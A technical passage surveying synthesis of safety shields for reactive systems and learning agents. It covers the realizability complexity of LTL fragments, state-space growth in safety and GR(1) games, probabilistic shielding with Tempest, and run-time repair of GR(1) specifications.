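Every behaviour satisfies the formula. If one signal arrives first, the matching half is true, and if they arrive together or not at all, both halves are true. The formula is therefore realizable without the controller doing anything. The translated formula is unrealizable, even if the translation captures each half perfectly, because the environment can send neither signal at the first step and wait for the controller to set $c$. If $c$ commits the controller to $p_2$ not coming first, the environment then sends $p_2$, and otherwise it sends $p_1$.

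This is the same error as playing the game on a nondeterministic automaton, except that the guess is now an output. To fix it, the translation would have to keep both options open until the inputs determine which one applies. When the disjunction is inside an "always", new options arise at every step, and tracking which ones remain open brings back the subset construction and its exponential blowup.

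Besides rejecting some realizable specifications, the translation can accept an unrealizable one because of its rule for "release". The argument for this rule implies that $\varphi_2\,R\,\varphi_1$ is realizable exactly when $\varphi_1$ is. Let $\varphi_1$ be "s is true now and false at the next step", where s is an output. A controller can satisfy $\varphi_1$ by setting s to true and then to false. But if $\varphi_2$ is always false, the release formula requires $\varphi_1$ to hold at every step, so s would have to be both true and false at the second step.

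Artale and colleagues (2023) report in a footnote that Arteche and Hermo have acknowledged a flaw in their article, but the footnote doesn't specify where the flaw is. The December 2021 text contains no correction. A later paper is also in tension with the claim. In *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications*, Hermo, Lucio and Sánchez (2022) use the same general form, α ∧ G ψ, and say that translating specifications into their language can make them at least exponentially longer.

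The 2022 paper also addresses the problem of splitting into cases too early. A tableau is a tree that breaks a formula into simpler cases. If a rule says that an output s must equal an input e at the next step, the usual tableau rules immediately split it into "both true next" and "both false next". The environment can then defeat either branch, even though a controller could satisfy the rule by copying e when it arrives. Hermo and colleagues rewrite formulas into a normal form that keeps such cases together until the environment has chosen its input.

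The 2021 preprint's results for the simpler form still hold, because they do not rely on the faulty translation. Realizability for α ∧ G ψ, where "next" is the only temporal operator in ψ, is EXPTIME-complete. For the upper bound, if ψ refers to at most $d$ steps ahead and there are $k$ inputs and outputs, remembering the last $d$ steps is enough and takes $k \times d$ bits. For hardness, the controller simulates an alternating Turing machine with a tape of polynomial length. It has one output for each cell, so it can write the whole tape in a single step. This is not possible in the proof for full LTL, where the tape is exponentially long.

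The valve rules of the water tank have exactly this form, with $d = 3$. Shifting one of them back by three steps gives an equivalent past-time rule:

$$G\big((YYY\,\text{open} \land YY\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (Y\,\text{close} \land \text{close})\big)$$

There are only eight possible sequences of three valve settings, so it is no surprise that six states were enough.

### Extended Bounded Response LTL

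Cimatti and colleagues designed Extended Bounded Response LTL to express more than rules over fixed-length windows while staying within single exponential time. Arteche and Hermo describe its formulas as having several layers. The bottom layer consists of bounded formulas, which may use "and", "or", "not", "next" and "until" with a numerical deadline. The next layer adds "always" and "release", but only a bounded formula may stand on the left of a "release", and only "and" may join the results. The outermost layer again allows "or", now between open-ended requirements. An extended version also permits past-time formulas in the bottom layer.

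The restrictions on "or" account for most of the reduction in computation. An "or" at the outermost level adds little computation, because a program can run one deterministic automaton for each half and report a violation when both have failed. This handles the rule about $p_1$ and $p_2$ correctly, without requiring any commitment from the controller. Inside an "always", the same choice would arise again at every step. The grammar excludes this pattern, which the repeated-block rule needs.

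| How the engineer writes the rule | Covers every LTL safety property? | Realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-LTL | yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| "Always" over a past-time formula | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Extended Bounded Response LTL with past operators | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Extended Bounded Response LTL without them | no | EXPTIME-complete |
| "Always" over a formula with only "next" | no | EXPTIME-complete |
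| "Next" and "always", nested freely | no | EXPTIME-hard, solvable in exponential space |

Past operators add nothing to what full LTL can express, but *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) shows that the bounded language is strictly weaker without them. For example, the alarm rule G(alarm → G still) has no equivalent in the version without past operators, but can be written as G(O alarm → still) in the version that has them.

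The EXPTIME result holds only if a deadline of 600 steps adds 600 symbols to the specification's length, rather than three digits. If deadlines are written in decimal or binary, the worst case rises to 2EXPTIME again. Many deadline rules need only a counter, but some need a full record of past inputs. For example, if every output bit must equal the input bit from 600 steps earlier, the automaton needs $2^{600}$ states.

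The tableau method of Hermo and colleagues can sometimes handle a deadline without counting through every step. In one of their examples, an input e requires the controller to keep an output s true for the next $2^{100}$ steps, which is too many for a method that unfolds the deadline one step at a time. After two steps of the tableau, the remaining obligation has the same form as before, only one step shorter, which is enough to establish that the controller can meet it by keeping s true.

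### What the engineer has to do instead

These languages make synthesis faster by leaving more work to the person who writes the specification. For a past-time rule, the engineer has to phrase each requirement as a condition on what has happened so far. This works well for many of the rules a shield enforces, such as "the arm does not move if the alarm has sounded", but badly when a later event determines which earlier events mattered, because the engineer then has to list the cases. From the list, the engineer can at least tell how much computation the rule will need before running the synthesis tool. Extended Bounded Response LTL requires a number for every deadline, and a deadline that is too tight can make the specification unrealizable.

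An engineer can also skip the formula and write the specification automaton directly. This avoids translation and determinization, and solving the game takes time linear in the size of the automaton multiplied by that of the environment model. For the tank, the engineer would list six states and specify the transition for each observation in each state. The engineer has to decide what the automaton should remember, cover every combination of state and observation, and check that the result matches the intended rule, because a wrong transition would make the shield enforce the wrong rule.

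A short LTL formula can still be used to check such an automaton. Model checking, which tests whether every behaviour of a given machine satisfies a formula, needs only a nondeterministic automaton for the formula's negation. Alur and La Torre note that model checking is PSPACE-complete, so it avoids the second exponential. A similar test can find behaviours that satisfy the formula but that the automaton rejects. Rejecting them would make the shield stricter than necessary.

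Listing states by hand is practical only up to perhaps a few dozen. Beyond that, the engineer would describe the automaton as a small program with memory bits, like the 27-bit register of the completion detector. Such a description can be very short, but the number of states is exponential in its length, as it is for a past-time formula.

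## The product game and its number of states

The specification automaton for the rule "no two vehicles may occupy the same cell" needs only one state besides the error state, because the current positions are enough to detect a collision. But with six vehicles on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, the product game has a trillion states, because the environment model has one state for each combination of vehicle positions.

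If the specification automaton has $|Q|$ states and the model has $|M|$ states, the product game has up to $|Q| \times |M|$ states. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a rule with a one-state automaton gives a shield with the same states as the model, apart from the error and paradise states. Simplifying such a rule further does not reduce the number of states.

### How each factor grows

A model with $n$ on/off variables has up to $2^n$ states, so each added sensor, switch or warning light can double the number of states. A model with thirty such variables can have about a billion states, even though the engineer may need only thirty short update rules to define it.

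The number of states multiplies in the same way when there are several rules. To enforce them together, the synthesis program runs their automata side by side, and a state of the combined automaton consists of one state from each. Suppose ten clients each have the rule "a request gets an answer within nine steps". Each automaton has ten states, because either no request is pending or the oldest one has waited between one and nine steps. The combined automaton can then have $10^{10}$ states, not counting those added by the environment model.

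The product of the rules' state counts is an upper bound, and the combined automaton is much smaller when the rules depend on the same information. One published shield restricts the waypoints that a human operator may send to an unmanned aircraft. The automaton that allows flights only between neighbouring waypoints has 16 states. Adding a rule to leave areas with poor radio contact after one step adds no states, because that rule depends only on the current waypoint, which the automaton already tracks. Adding instead a rule that the aircraft must reach its landing site within ten steps of a low-battery warning increases the number to 115, because the automaton must also count the steps since the warning.

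### Joining tanks and vehicles

Suppose several of the hot-water tanks share a supply pipe, and switching two valves in the same second would cause a pressure surge. The engineer adds a rule that at most one valve may switch per second. This rule requires no extra memory, because each tank's automaton already records whether its valve is open. For four tanks, the specification has 22 lines, four for each tank and one for each pair of valves.

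Without the shared rule, the engineer could solve four separate games with 2,408 states in total. The shared rule prevents this because it makes each tank's safety depend on the others. Suppose two tanks are down to between 1 and 2 litres, and both valves have been closed long enough to switch. Either tank would be safe alone, since the agent could open its valve immediately. With both tanks this low, the agent cannot guarantee that both stay safe, because it can open only one valve and the other tank may drop below 1 litre within the next second.

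The joint game therefore contains every combination of tank states, which gives $602^k$ states for $k$ tanks. (Merging all joint error states into one, and all joint paradise states into another, gives $600^k + 2$, which is about 1% less for four tanks.) For $k$ vehicles on a 10 by 10 grid, the number is $100^k$. The agent's choices multiply too, since each valve has two settings and each vehicle can move in four directions or stay where it is.

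| Tanks or vehicles | States with tanks | Memory at one bit per state | Joint valve settings | States with vehicles | Joint vehicle moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 602 | 75 bytes | 2 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | about 362,000 | 45 kB | 4 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 3 | about 218 million | 27 MB | 8 | 1 million | 125 |
| 4 | about 131 billion | 16 GB | 16 | 100 million | 625 |
| 5 | about 79 trillion | 9.9 TB | 32 | 10 billion | 3,125 |

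Recording whether each state belongs to the winning region takes one bit per state. For four tanks, that would fill the memory of the 16 GB desktop computer on which Alshiekh and colleagues solved the single tank in under a second. The linear-time algorithm needs more memory while it runs because it stores a count of the remaining safe actions at each state. With 16 joint actions, each count takes 5 bits, for a total of about 82 GB.

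Running time grows faster than memory because the algorithm has to process transitions. In the tank model, an open valve allows three responses (the level stays the same or rises by one or two slices) and a closed valve allows two. That gives five transitions per state for one tank and $5^4 = 625$ for four tanks. The whole four-tank game has about 82 trillion transitions. At an assumed 100 million transitions per second, solving it would take nine and a half days, and adding a fifth tank would raise this to 78 years. A good program would be somewhat faster because it can skip the many joint actions that lose immediately under the valve rules.

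Faster hardware helps very little against this kind of growth. A computer with 600 times as much memory can handle roughly one more tank.

### Linear in the graph, exponential in the description

The algorithm for safety games takes time linear in the size of the graph, but engineers don't write out a graph with 131 billion states. They supply a list of Boolean variables and a circuit, or an equivalent program, that computes the variables' next values from their current values, the agent's action and the environment's response. One tank takes ten variables, seven for the level and three for the valve's history, so four tanks take 40.

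A program can expand such a description into a graph with at most $2^n$ states for $n$ variables and then run the linear algorithm. This takes time exponential in the length of the description. No algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case, because deciding who wins a safety game in this form is EXPTIME-complete.

The hardness proof simulates an alternating Turing machine whose tape has polynomial length, much as Arteche and Hermo did for rules about short windows of time:

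1. Use the Boolean variables to store the tape, the position of the machine's head and its internal state.
2. Build a circuit that computes one step of the machine. This circuit is small because each step changes only the cells around the head.
3. Let the environment make the existential choices and the agent the universal ones.
4. Treat acceptance as the error state.

The environment can then force an error exactly when the machine accepts. Alternating machines with polynomial space can solve every problem in EXPTIME, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these games would give one for all those problems. Some of them provably take more than polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists.

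The simulation uses a fixed number of Boolean variables for each tape cell, which further strengthens the lower bound. In the worst case, the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of variables $n$, which rules out running times such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$.

The bound covers every algorithm that always answers correctly, however it stores the states. A compact data structure or a better constraint solver may be fast on many games but cannot be fast on all of them. Checking each action only when the agent proposes it, rather than in advance, does not avoid the problem either. An action is safe only if every state it may lead to is winning, so a program that could quickly check actions in any game could also quickly determine who wins from the initial state.

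The result does not rule out methods that exploit the structure of particular games. The four tanks are copies of one machine connected by a simple rule, while the games in the hardness proof can encode arbitrary computations. The bound also applies only to the description the engineer supplies, so a model with fewer variables reduces the computation needed.

If a past-time rule needs $m$ bits of memory and such a model has $n$ variables, the game has at most $2^{m+n}$ states, so the rule does not add another exponential. A future-time rule can add one, because its automaton alone may be doubly exponential in size.

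### Why hardware shields need a larger game

Bloem and colleagues designed the first shields for hardware, to correct the outputs of circuits such as traffic-light controllers. These shields have no environment model, so they must handle every sequence of inputs. The game used to synthesize them can still be exponentially larger than the specification automaton, because the shield must also return control to the circuit soon after an error.

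Suppose a controller runs the lights for two roads. The lights must never both be green, and green may not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both are red. An automaton with three states, plus an error state, can check both rules. Suppose both lights are red and the faulty controller outputs green for both. The shield could respond by giving only the second road a green light. If the controller next outputs green for the first road only, the shield has to override it again, because green would otherwise pass directly from one road to the other. If the shield had kept both lights red at the first error, it could have accepted the controller's next output.

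The shield can't know which correct output the controller meant to give. It therefore tracks every state that the specification automaton could have reached if the controller had given some correct output. This is another subset construction. An automaton with $|Q|$ states has $2^{|Q|}$ sets of possible states, and the game also has to record the automaton's actual state, whether the shield is still recovering from an error and whether it has just changed an output. The number of game states is at most

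$$2^{|Q|} \times |Q| \times 2 \times 2 = 4\,|Q|\,2^{|Q|}.$$

For the traffic light, this is 96 states. An automaton with 14 states already gives a bound of 917,504.

A winning strategy in this game yields a $k$-stabilizing shield, which changes the outputs for at most $k$ consecutive steps after each error. The synthesis program first solves a safety game to ensure that the outputs always obey the rule and that the shield intervenes only when necessary. It then solves a Büchi game, in which recovery must end infinitely often. The standard algorithm for Büchi games can take time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. For some rules no fixed $k$ exists, and the program can instead compute an admissible shield, which recovers as soon as possible if the circuit's behavior allows it.

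Published measurements show how much tracking the possible intended states can increase synthesis time and shield size. One test rule, whose automaton has 14 states, requires that after a signal q, a signal p arrive within 12 steps and before a signal r. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, synthesis took 168 seconds and produced a shield with 49,840 logic gates. The researchers then allowed the shield to stop tracking if a second error occurred before it had recovered from the first. This reduced synthesis time to 5.4 seconds and the shield to 2,901 gates. The simpler shield still enforces the rule after a second error but no longer tries to return control quickly.

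For other rules, synthesis stayed fast and the shield stayed small even when the automaton was large, because an error left only a few possible intended states. One such rule applies to an arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared data bus. It forbids a new transfer until a locked transfer of four units has finished. The tool synthesized the shield in a fraction of a second, and after optimization the shield needed only 4 bits of memory and 77 gates.

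A learning agent observes the state that results from the executed action and chooses its next action from there, even if the shield replaced its previous choice. The shield therefore does not have to guess what the agent intended, and its product game avoids this particular exponential blowup.

The waypoint shield for the unmanned aircraft has no such tracking either, but its synthesis times include computing a separate shield for every subset of the rules. The program used these shields to explain to the operator which rules made an action unsafe. With four rules in force, the automaton had 100 states and synthesis took 12.48 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Four rules have 15 non-empty subsets, and each further rule roughly doubles the number.

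### State counts in the experiments with learning agents

The 602 states of the water tank belong to a reduced model that divides the continuous water level into discrete levels and omits the heater. Alshiekh and colleagues give no state counts for their other experiments.

Their two grid worlds use precise models, so one can estimate the number of states in each game. In the 9 by 9 grid, the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. With 81 cells and three automaton states, the game has at most 243 states, not counting the error and paradise states. In the 15 by 9 grid, the robot must avoid a moving opponent, and the two positions give at most $135^2 = 18{,}225$ combinations. Both estimates assume that the models track only positions. Synthesis took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second, although the second game could be 75 times as large. At this scale,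 fixed overhead probably accounts for much of the time, so these times are a poor guide to how long a large game would take.

The simulated car drives in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and its full state is its position and heading. The shield's only input is the side on which a wall is less than 60 pixels away, so the synthesis time of 2 seconds applies to a heavily reduced model. The researchers report no synthesis time for the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the agent learned from screen images while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board.

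### Where "billions of states" comes from

Könighofer and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that current methods handle environments with billions of states, the largest figure in the literature on shields for learning agents. They cited a 2020 conference paper on probabilistic shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a 2018 preprint by the same team as the conference paper (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues), had already described such shields. A probabilistic shield blocks actions that carry too much risk compared with the safest available action, whereas a classical shield blocks every action that could possibly lead to a violation.

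The main experiment uses the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model has to record which dots remain, so each dot doubles the number of states, and the model for one maze has roughly $10^{50}$. Whether a ghost catches Pac-Man doesn't depend on the dots, so Jansen and colleagues removed them and kept only the positions and whose turn it is. This left about $10^{12}$ states, a reduction by a factor of $10^{38}$, which corresponds to about 126 dots.

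Even the reduced model was far too large to solve in one piece. The program considered only the next ten steps, computed the shield separately for each situation and treated each ghost on its own. A model checker then analysed many smaller models with roughly a million states each:

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 seconds |
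| 17 by 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 seconds |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 seconds |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 seconds |

The largest instance took about five and a half hours on a computer with 16 GB of memory, which was enough because the program never had to hold the whole model at once.

The shield therefore covers a reduced model with a trillion states, but the models that the program solved had about a million. The shield's guarantee is also weaker than a safety game's, because it limits risk only over the next ten steps and relies on probabilities that the researchers estimated by watching the ghosts move. The experiment does not show that anyone can solve a worst-case safety game with billions of states and no limit on the number of steps.

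### Tempest in 2026

Tempest, a tool for synthesizing shields, builds on the probabilistic model checker Storm. Könighofer and colleagues used Tempest for the demonstrations in their survey. In June 2026, its developers added a Python library, TempestPy, that connects it to common reinforcement-learning software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) explains that users previously had to extract the shield from Tempest's output and write their own code to connect it to the agent.

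The user describes the environment in PRISM, a modelling language based on variables and update rules. For each state $s$ and action $a$, Tempest computes the risk of a violation within $h$ steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation in the remaining steps. The horizon can also be unlimited. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user chooses. When other players in the model act as opponents and the threshold is zero, the shield must keep the agent safe whatever they do, much as in a classical safety game.

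Storing these risks takes far more memory than storing a winning region. Suppose five vehicles share the 10 by 10 grid and the shield controls one of them, which has five possible moves. The winning region takes 1.25 GB at one bit per state. The risk table, with an eight-byte number for each state and move, takes 400 GB.

The new version also generates PRISM models automatically for a family of grid worlds, which removes much of the modelling work but doesn't make the resulting state spaces smaller. A user can add another moving opponent with a short list of tasks, but on a 10 by 10 grid the opponent's position alone can multiply the number of states by 100.

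Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on two grid worlds, one with slippery tiles beside lava and one with a patrolling opponent. They report rewards and safety violations but no state counts, synthesis times or memory use. Tempest still represents every state explicitly during shield synthesis, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which works with whole sets of states at once.

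## GR(1): progress requirements at lower cost

A shield that enforces only safety properties will let a robot stand still forever, because a robot that never moves never hits anything. It may also let the robot enter a state from which it can no longer do its task. Suppose a delivery robot has to keep visiting two rooms, A and B, connected by a door that opens and closes by itself. Room B has a ramp down to a cellar, and the ramp is too steep for the robot to climb back up. If the only safety rule is that the robot must not drive through the closed door, a maximally permissive safety shield allows it to go down the ramp, after which it can never make another delivery.

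The specification lacks a recurring goal. In LTL, the recurring goal G F p ("always eventually p") means that p holds infinitely often. The algorithm for safety games can't handle such a goal because it is not a safety property. Synthesis from full LTL can, but it may take doubly exponential time. Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), is a restricted form of LTL that includes recurring goals and needs only single exponential time.

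### Assumptions and guarantees

A GR(1) specification, as Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, define it, lists the same three kinds of requirement for the environment ($e$) and for the system ($s$):

$$\Big(\theta_e \land G\,\rho_e \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} G F\,J^e_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta_s \land G\,\rho_s \land \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n} G F\,J^s_j\Big)$$

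- $\theta$ is an initial condition.
- $\rho$ contains the safety rules, which relate the values at one step to the values at the next.
- Each $J$ is a condition that must hold again and again.

If the environment satisfies its initial condition, safety rules and recurring assumptions, the system must satisfy its own initial condition, safety rules and recurring goals. For a shield, $\rho_e$ serves as the environment model. The delivery robot has two recurring goals, "in A" and "in B", and needs one recurring assumption, "the door is open". Without that assumption, the environment could keep the door shut forever, and no robot could achieve both goals.

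### Three nested loops

The robot's game has six states, because the robot can be in three places and the door can be open or closed. At each step the door opens or closes first, and then the robot stays or moves. It can change rooms only if the door is now open, but it can always take the ramp from B to the cellar.

The algorithm finds the winning region with three nested fixpoint loops. Each loop repeats an operation on a set of states until the set stops changing.

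- The outer loop maintains the set $Z$ of states that might be winning. It starts with all states and removes those from which the robot can't reach some goal while staying able to pursue the next one.
- The middle loop takes one goal at a time and collects the states from which the robot can get there. This set, $Y$, starts empty and grows in layers.
- The inner loop accounts for waiting. It looks for states from which the robot can either make progress towards the goal or stay forever where a recurring assumption is false. Its set starts large and shrinks.

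For the goal "in A", with all six states still in $Z$, the computation goes as follows:

1. Both states in room A enter $Y$ immediately.
2. "In B, door closed" enters in the same round, thanks to the inner loop. If the door opens, the robot drives to A. The environment can prevent this only by keeping the door closed forever, which breaks the assumption.
3. The inner loop also considers "in the cellar, door closed" but drops it, because the robot is still stuck when the door opens.
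4. "In B, door open" enters in the second round. If the door stays open, the robot drives to A. If the door closes first, the game moves to "in B, door closed", which is already in $Y$.
5. The third round adds nothing. The cellar states are not in $Y$, so they leave $Z$.

The computation for the goal "in B" is the same with the rooms swapped, and it removes no more states. Another pass of the outer loop removes none either, so the winning region is the four states in which the robot is in A or B. A shield that keeps the robot in this region blocks the ramp, even though taking the ramp breaks no safety rule.

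The layers of $Y$ also provide a controller. Its only extra memory is a counter that tracks which goal is next, with one value for each goal. The controller moves to a lower layer whenever it can, and otherwise waits where the assumption is false. When it reaches the goal, it switches to the next one.

### Quadratic in states, exponential in variables

Bloem and colleagues measure the computation in symbolic steps. Each step takes a set of states and computes every state from which the system can force the game into that set on the next move. A program can do this without listing the states if it stores sets as binary decision diagrams. With $N$ states, $m$ recurring assumptions and $n$ recurring goals, the algorithm takes $O(nmN^2)$ symbolic steps. The three loops would give a factor of $N^3$ if the program started each inner computation from scratch instead of from an earlier result.

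A program that handles states one by one takes $O(nmNT)$ time, where $T$ is the number of transitions. A safety game takes only $O(T)$, so recurring goals can multiply the running time by up to $nmN$, ignoring constants. For a single water tank with one goal and one assumption, this raises the bound from about 3,000 operations to 1.8 million, which is still trivial, but for four tanks it multiplies the bound by 131 billion.

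Adding goals adds little to the solving time because every GR(1) game can be turned into a parity game with only three priorities (the numbers that label its states), however many assumptions and goals there are. Standard algorithms solve parity games in polynomial time when the number of priorities is fixed.

The often-cited polynomial-time bound for GR(1) synthesis holds only when the input is measured by its number of states, $N$. Each added Boolean variable can double $N$ and so quadruple the bound on symbolic steps. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for the submarine game *Seaquest*. The shield has 25 Boolean variables, five recurring assumptions and four recurring goals, which gives a bound of about $2 \times 10^{16}$ symbolic steps, or some 700 years at a million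 steps per second. The synthesis tool did produce the shield, so its loops must have stopped far short of the bound.

Ehlers (2013), in *Symmetric and Efficient Synthesis*, proved that GR(1) realizability is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some inputs. His proof simulates an alternating Turing machine, much as Arteche and Hermo later did for rules about short windows of time. A single input bit selects the option at each universal choice, and the only recurring goal is that the machine be in an accepting state. The specification has no assumptions, so the problem is EXPTIME-complete even without them.

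Safety games described by variables and update rules are also EXPTIME-complete. Adding recurring goals therefore multiplies the running time by a polynomial in the number of states, but does not introduce another exponential in the number of variables.

### Requirements that need extra variables

Many requirements outside the GR(1) form can be rewritten to fit it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" becomes a recurring goal if the engineer adds a variable that records whether a request is pending and requires the system to return infinitely often to a state where none is pending. Bloem and colleagues also allow past-time formulas, whose truth a few extra variables can track deterministically. Arteche and Hermo handle "keep the output on until the input arrives, if it ever does" the same way, with one variable that records whether the input is still missing.

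Each of these variables can quadruple the bound, so ten of them can multiply it by about a million. The engineer's choice of variables therefore matters a great deal. Ehlers reports that researchers formalized a standard benchmark, the AMBA hardware bus arbiter, three times for GR(1) synthesis, and that each rewrite made synthesis faster.

GR(1) avoids the second exponential blowup of full LTL synthesis because the engineer supplies deterministic automata or equivalent rules. This doesn't help if the automaton is enormous, as it is for the repeated-block rule.

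Other requirements, such as stability, don't fit GR(1) even with extra variables. Stability, written F G p, means that p may fail a finite number of times but must eventually hold forever. An engineer might want this for a robot that should recover from a disturbance. If the controller can detect when the last failure has passed, it can signal that stability has begun, and GR(1) can express the rest. When the last failure depends on future inputs, the controller can't detect this, and the synthesis tool may wrongly report that no controller exists.

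Ehlers extended GR(1) to cover stability, which requires a parity game with five priorities instead of three. He also showed that it can't be extended much further while keeping the number of priorities fixed. Solving games whose guarantees include many separate conditions of the form "if p recurs, then q recurs" is co-NP-complete, so a translation into a polynomially larger parity game with a fixed number of priorities would imply that P equals NP.

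### Why progress conflicts with permissiveness

A shield that always permits one more step of waiting lets the robot wait forever. A shield could instead force the robot to move after ten waits, but one that allows eleven would be more permissive and would still guarantee progress. The same is true of any other limit, so no shield that guarantees progress is the most permissive one.

The controller built from the layers of $Y$ avoids the problem because it cannot idle. It must move to a lower layer unless it is waiting for an assumption to come true. This guarantees that the robot reaches its goals, but it would leave a learning agent few choices.

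Another option is to give each goal a deadline, which turns it into a safety property with a maximally permissive shield. The shield then has to count steps, so two goals with deadlines of 100 steps can multiply the number of states by 10,000. The recurring assumption needs a deadline too, because the robot can't be guaranteed to reach A within 100 steps if the door may stay closed for 200.

Georgescu and colleagues choose a weaker guarantee. Their shield allows every action that keeps the agent in the GR(1) winning region, so the goals always remain achievable but the agent may never pursue them. For the delivery robot, such a shield would block the ramp but let the robot stand still in B forever, so the reward would have to give it a reason to move. The formula they print for the shield checks only the system's safety rules. To keep the goals achievable, it must also require that the next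 state be in the winning region.

### Winning by breaking the assumptions

Because a GR(1) specification is an implication, a controller can satisfy it by making the left-hand side false. Bloem and colleagues give an example with one input x and one output y. The environment must always keep x on and must make x and y equal again and again. The system must keep y equal to x at every step and turn y off again and again. It can't do both because x is always on, but under the plain implication, a controller that always sets y to the opposite of x wins. It breaks its own safety rule at every step, but x and y are never equal, so the environment's recurring assumption fails.

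The GR(1) algorithm avoids this by using a stricter meaning, under which the system must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. The example is then unrealizable, and the engineer learns that the requirements conflict. Ehlers points out that if the assumptions contradict each other, every controller satisfies the implication, yet a GR(1) tool may report that no controller exists. Bloem and colleagues argue that the strict meaning is closer to what engineers want, and show how to recover the plain meaning with two extra variables. The strict meaning is clearly preferable for a shield, because a collision is still unacceptable if the door never opens afterwards.

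The strict meaning still lets a controller make a recurring assumption false without breaking any safety rule. Suppose the cellar contains a switch that holds the door shut. A robot in the cellar can press it forever, so the door never opens again and the assumption fails. The inner loop counts this as winning, so the cellar states join the winning region and the shield no longer blocks the ramp. To prevent this, the engineer can weaken the assumption to "again and again, the door is open or the robot is pressing the switch", so that pressing the switch no longer makes it false.

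### Finding assumptions that hold

A specification may be unrealizable only because it lacks an assumption. Georgescu and colleagues found this with a mine pump that must run after high water but stay off after methane, which could explode. When they added the goal that high water must always eventually clear, the specification became unrealizable, because methane might never go away. They had to assume that there would always eventually be two steps in a row without methane. The realizability check revealed that an assumption was missing, but it couldn't show whether the new one is true of any real mine.

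Learning the assumptions from recorded behaviour is also difficult. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) explain that general tools for learning LTL formulas don't separate assumptions from guarantees. Synthesis then has to treat every input as hostile, and the formula is often unrealizable. Their tool searches only for GR(1) formulas and is given which variables belong to the environment and which to the system. With 20 good and 20 bad runs per benchmark, padded to six steps, it found a formula within three minutes for 38 of 60 benchmarks from outside GR(1). A formula that separates 40 short runs can still be wrong about the environment, and for a shield someone would first have to collect examples of bad behaviour.

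### Repairing the specification at run time

If an assumption turns out to be false, the original shield guarantees nothing. Georgescu and colleagues respond by changing the specification while the system is running:

1. A monitor compares each step with the environment's safety rules and pauses the agent when one fails.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened.
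3. A GR(1) synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees.
4. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy with which the environment would force a violation. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until the specification is realizable.
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the mine-pump experiment, the original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. During deployment they did, so the two pump rules conflicted. The repair dropped the assumption and required pumping after high water only if there was no methane. The researchers trained each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 10 runs:

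| Controller | Reward in deployment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The adaptive shield replaced 19% of the agent's actions, compared with 40% for the fixed shield. The learning agent also earned much more reward than the fixed controller that obeyed the same repaired rules, which is a good reason to use a shield instead of a complete synthesized controller. But success here means obeying the rules as weakened by the repair, and it doesn't require high water to eventually clear.

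In *Seaquest*, the specification assumed that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the test, the loss doubled once the supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The repair kept the oxygen rule but deleted two of the four recurring goals, those for rescuing divers at depths of 68 and 92. The submarine moves 4 depth units per step, so a return trip to 68 takes 34 moves and would use more than 64 units at the faster rate.

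After the change, agents with the original shield ran out of oxygen in almost every run and scored nothing. Agents with the adaptive shield never ran out and scored 59 on average, down from 225 in training. Agents with a shield computed in advance from the repaired specification scored 76. Agents trained with two methods that use constraints instead of shields also never ran out of oxygen, but they scored 20 and 22. The adaptive shield's lead over these two methods is uncertain because each method had only five training runs and the standard error on the adaptive score was 20. The researchers counted only oxygen safety as success because their shield can't enforce the rescue goals, so neither experiment tests whether agents keep making the progress that the specification requires.

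The paper gives no repair times, but it warns that communication between the learning program and the synthesis tool can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. Pausing the agent is harmless in a simulator, but a real submarine would keep using oxygen while it waited for a new shield.

The monitor also can't detect a broken recurring assumption, because no finite record proves that the methane will never clear. It can warn the operators after a long wait, but the warning doesn't immediately trigger a repair.

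Even an instant repair may come too late, because the old shield may have already let the agent reach a state from which the new specification is unrealizable. In the *Seaquest* test, the submarine could be at most 17 moves below the surface when its oxygen reached 48 units, and surfacing from there takes 34 units at the faster rate. If the faster rate had begun at 40 units, the old shield could already have let the submarine reach the bottom, 23 moves down. Surfacing would then take 46 units, and only weakening the oxygen rule would make the specification realizable from that state.

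## Hidden state and delayed observation

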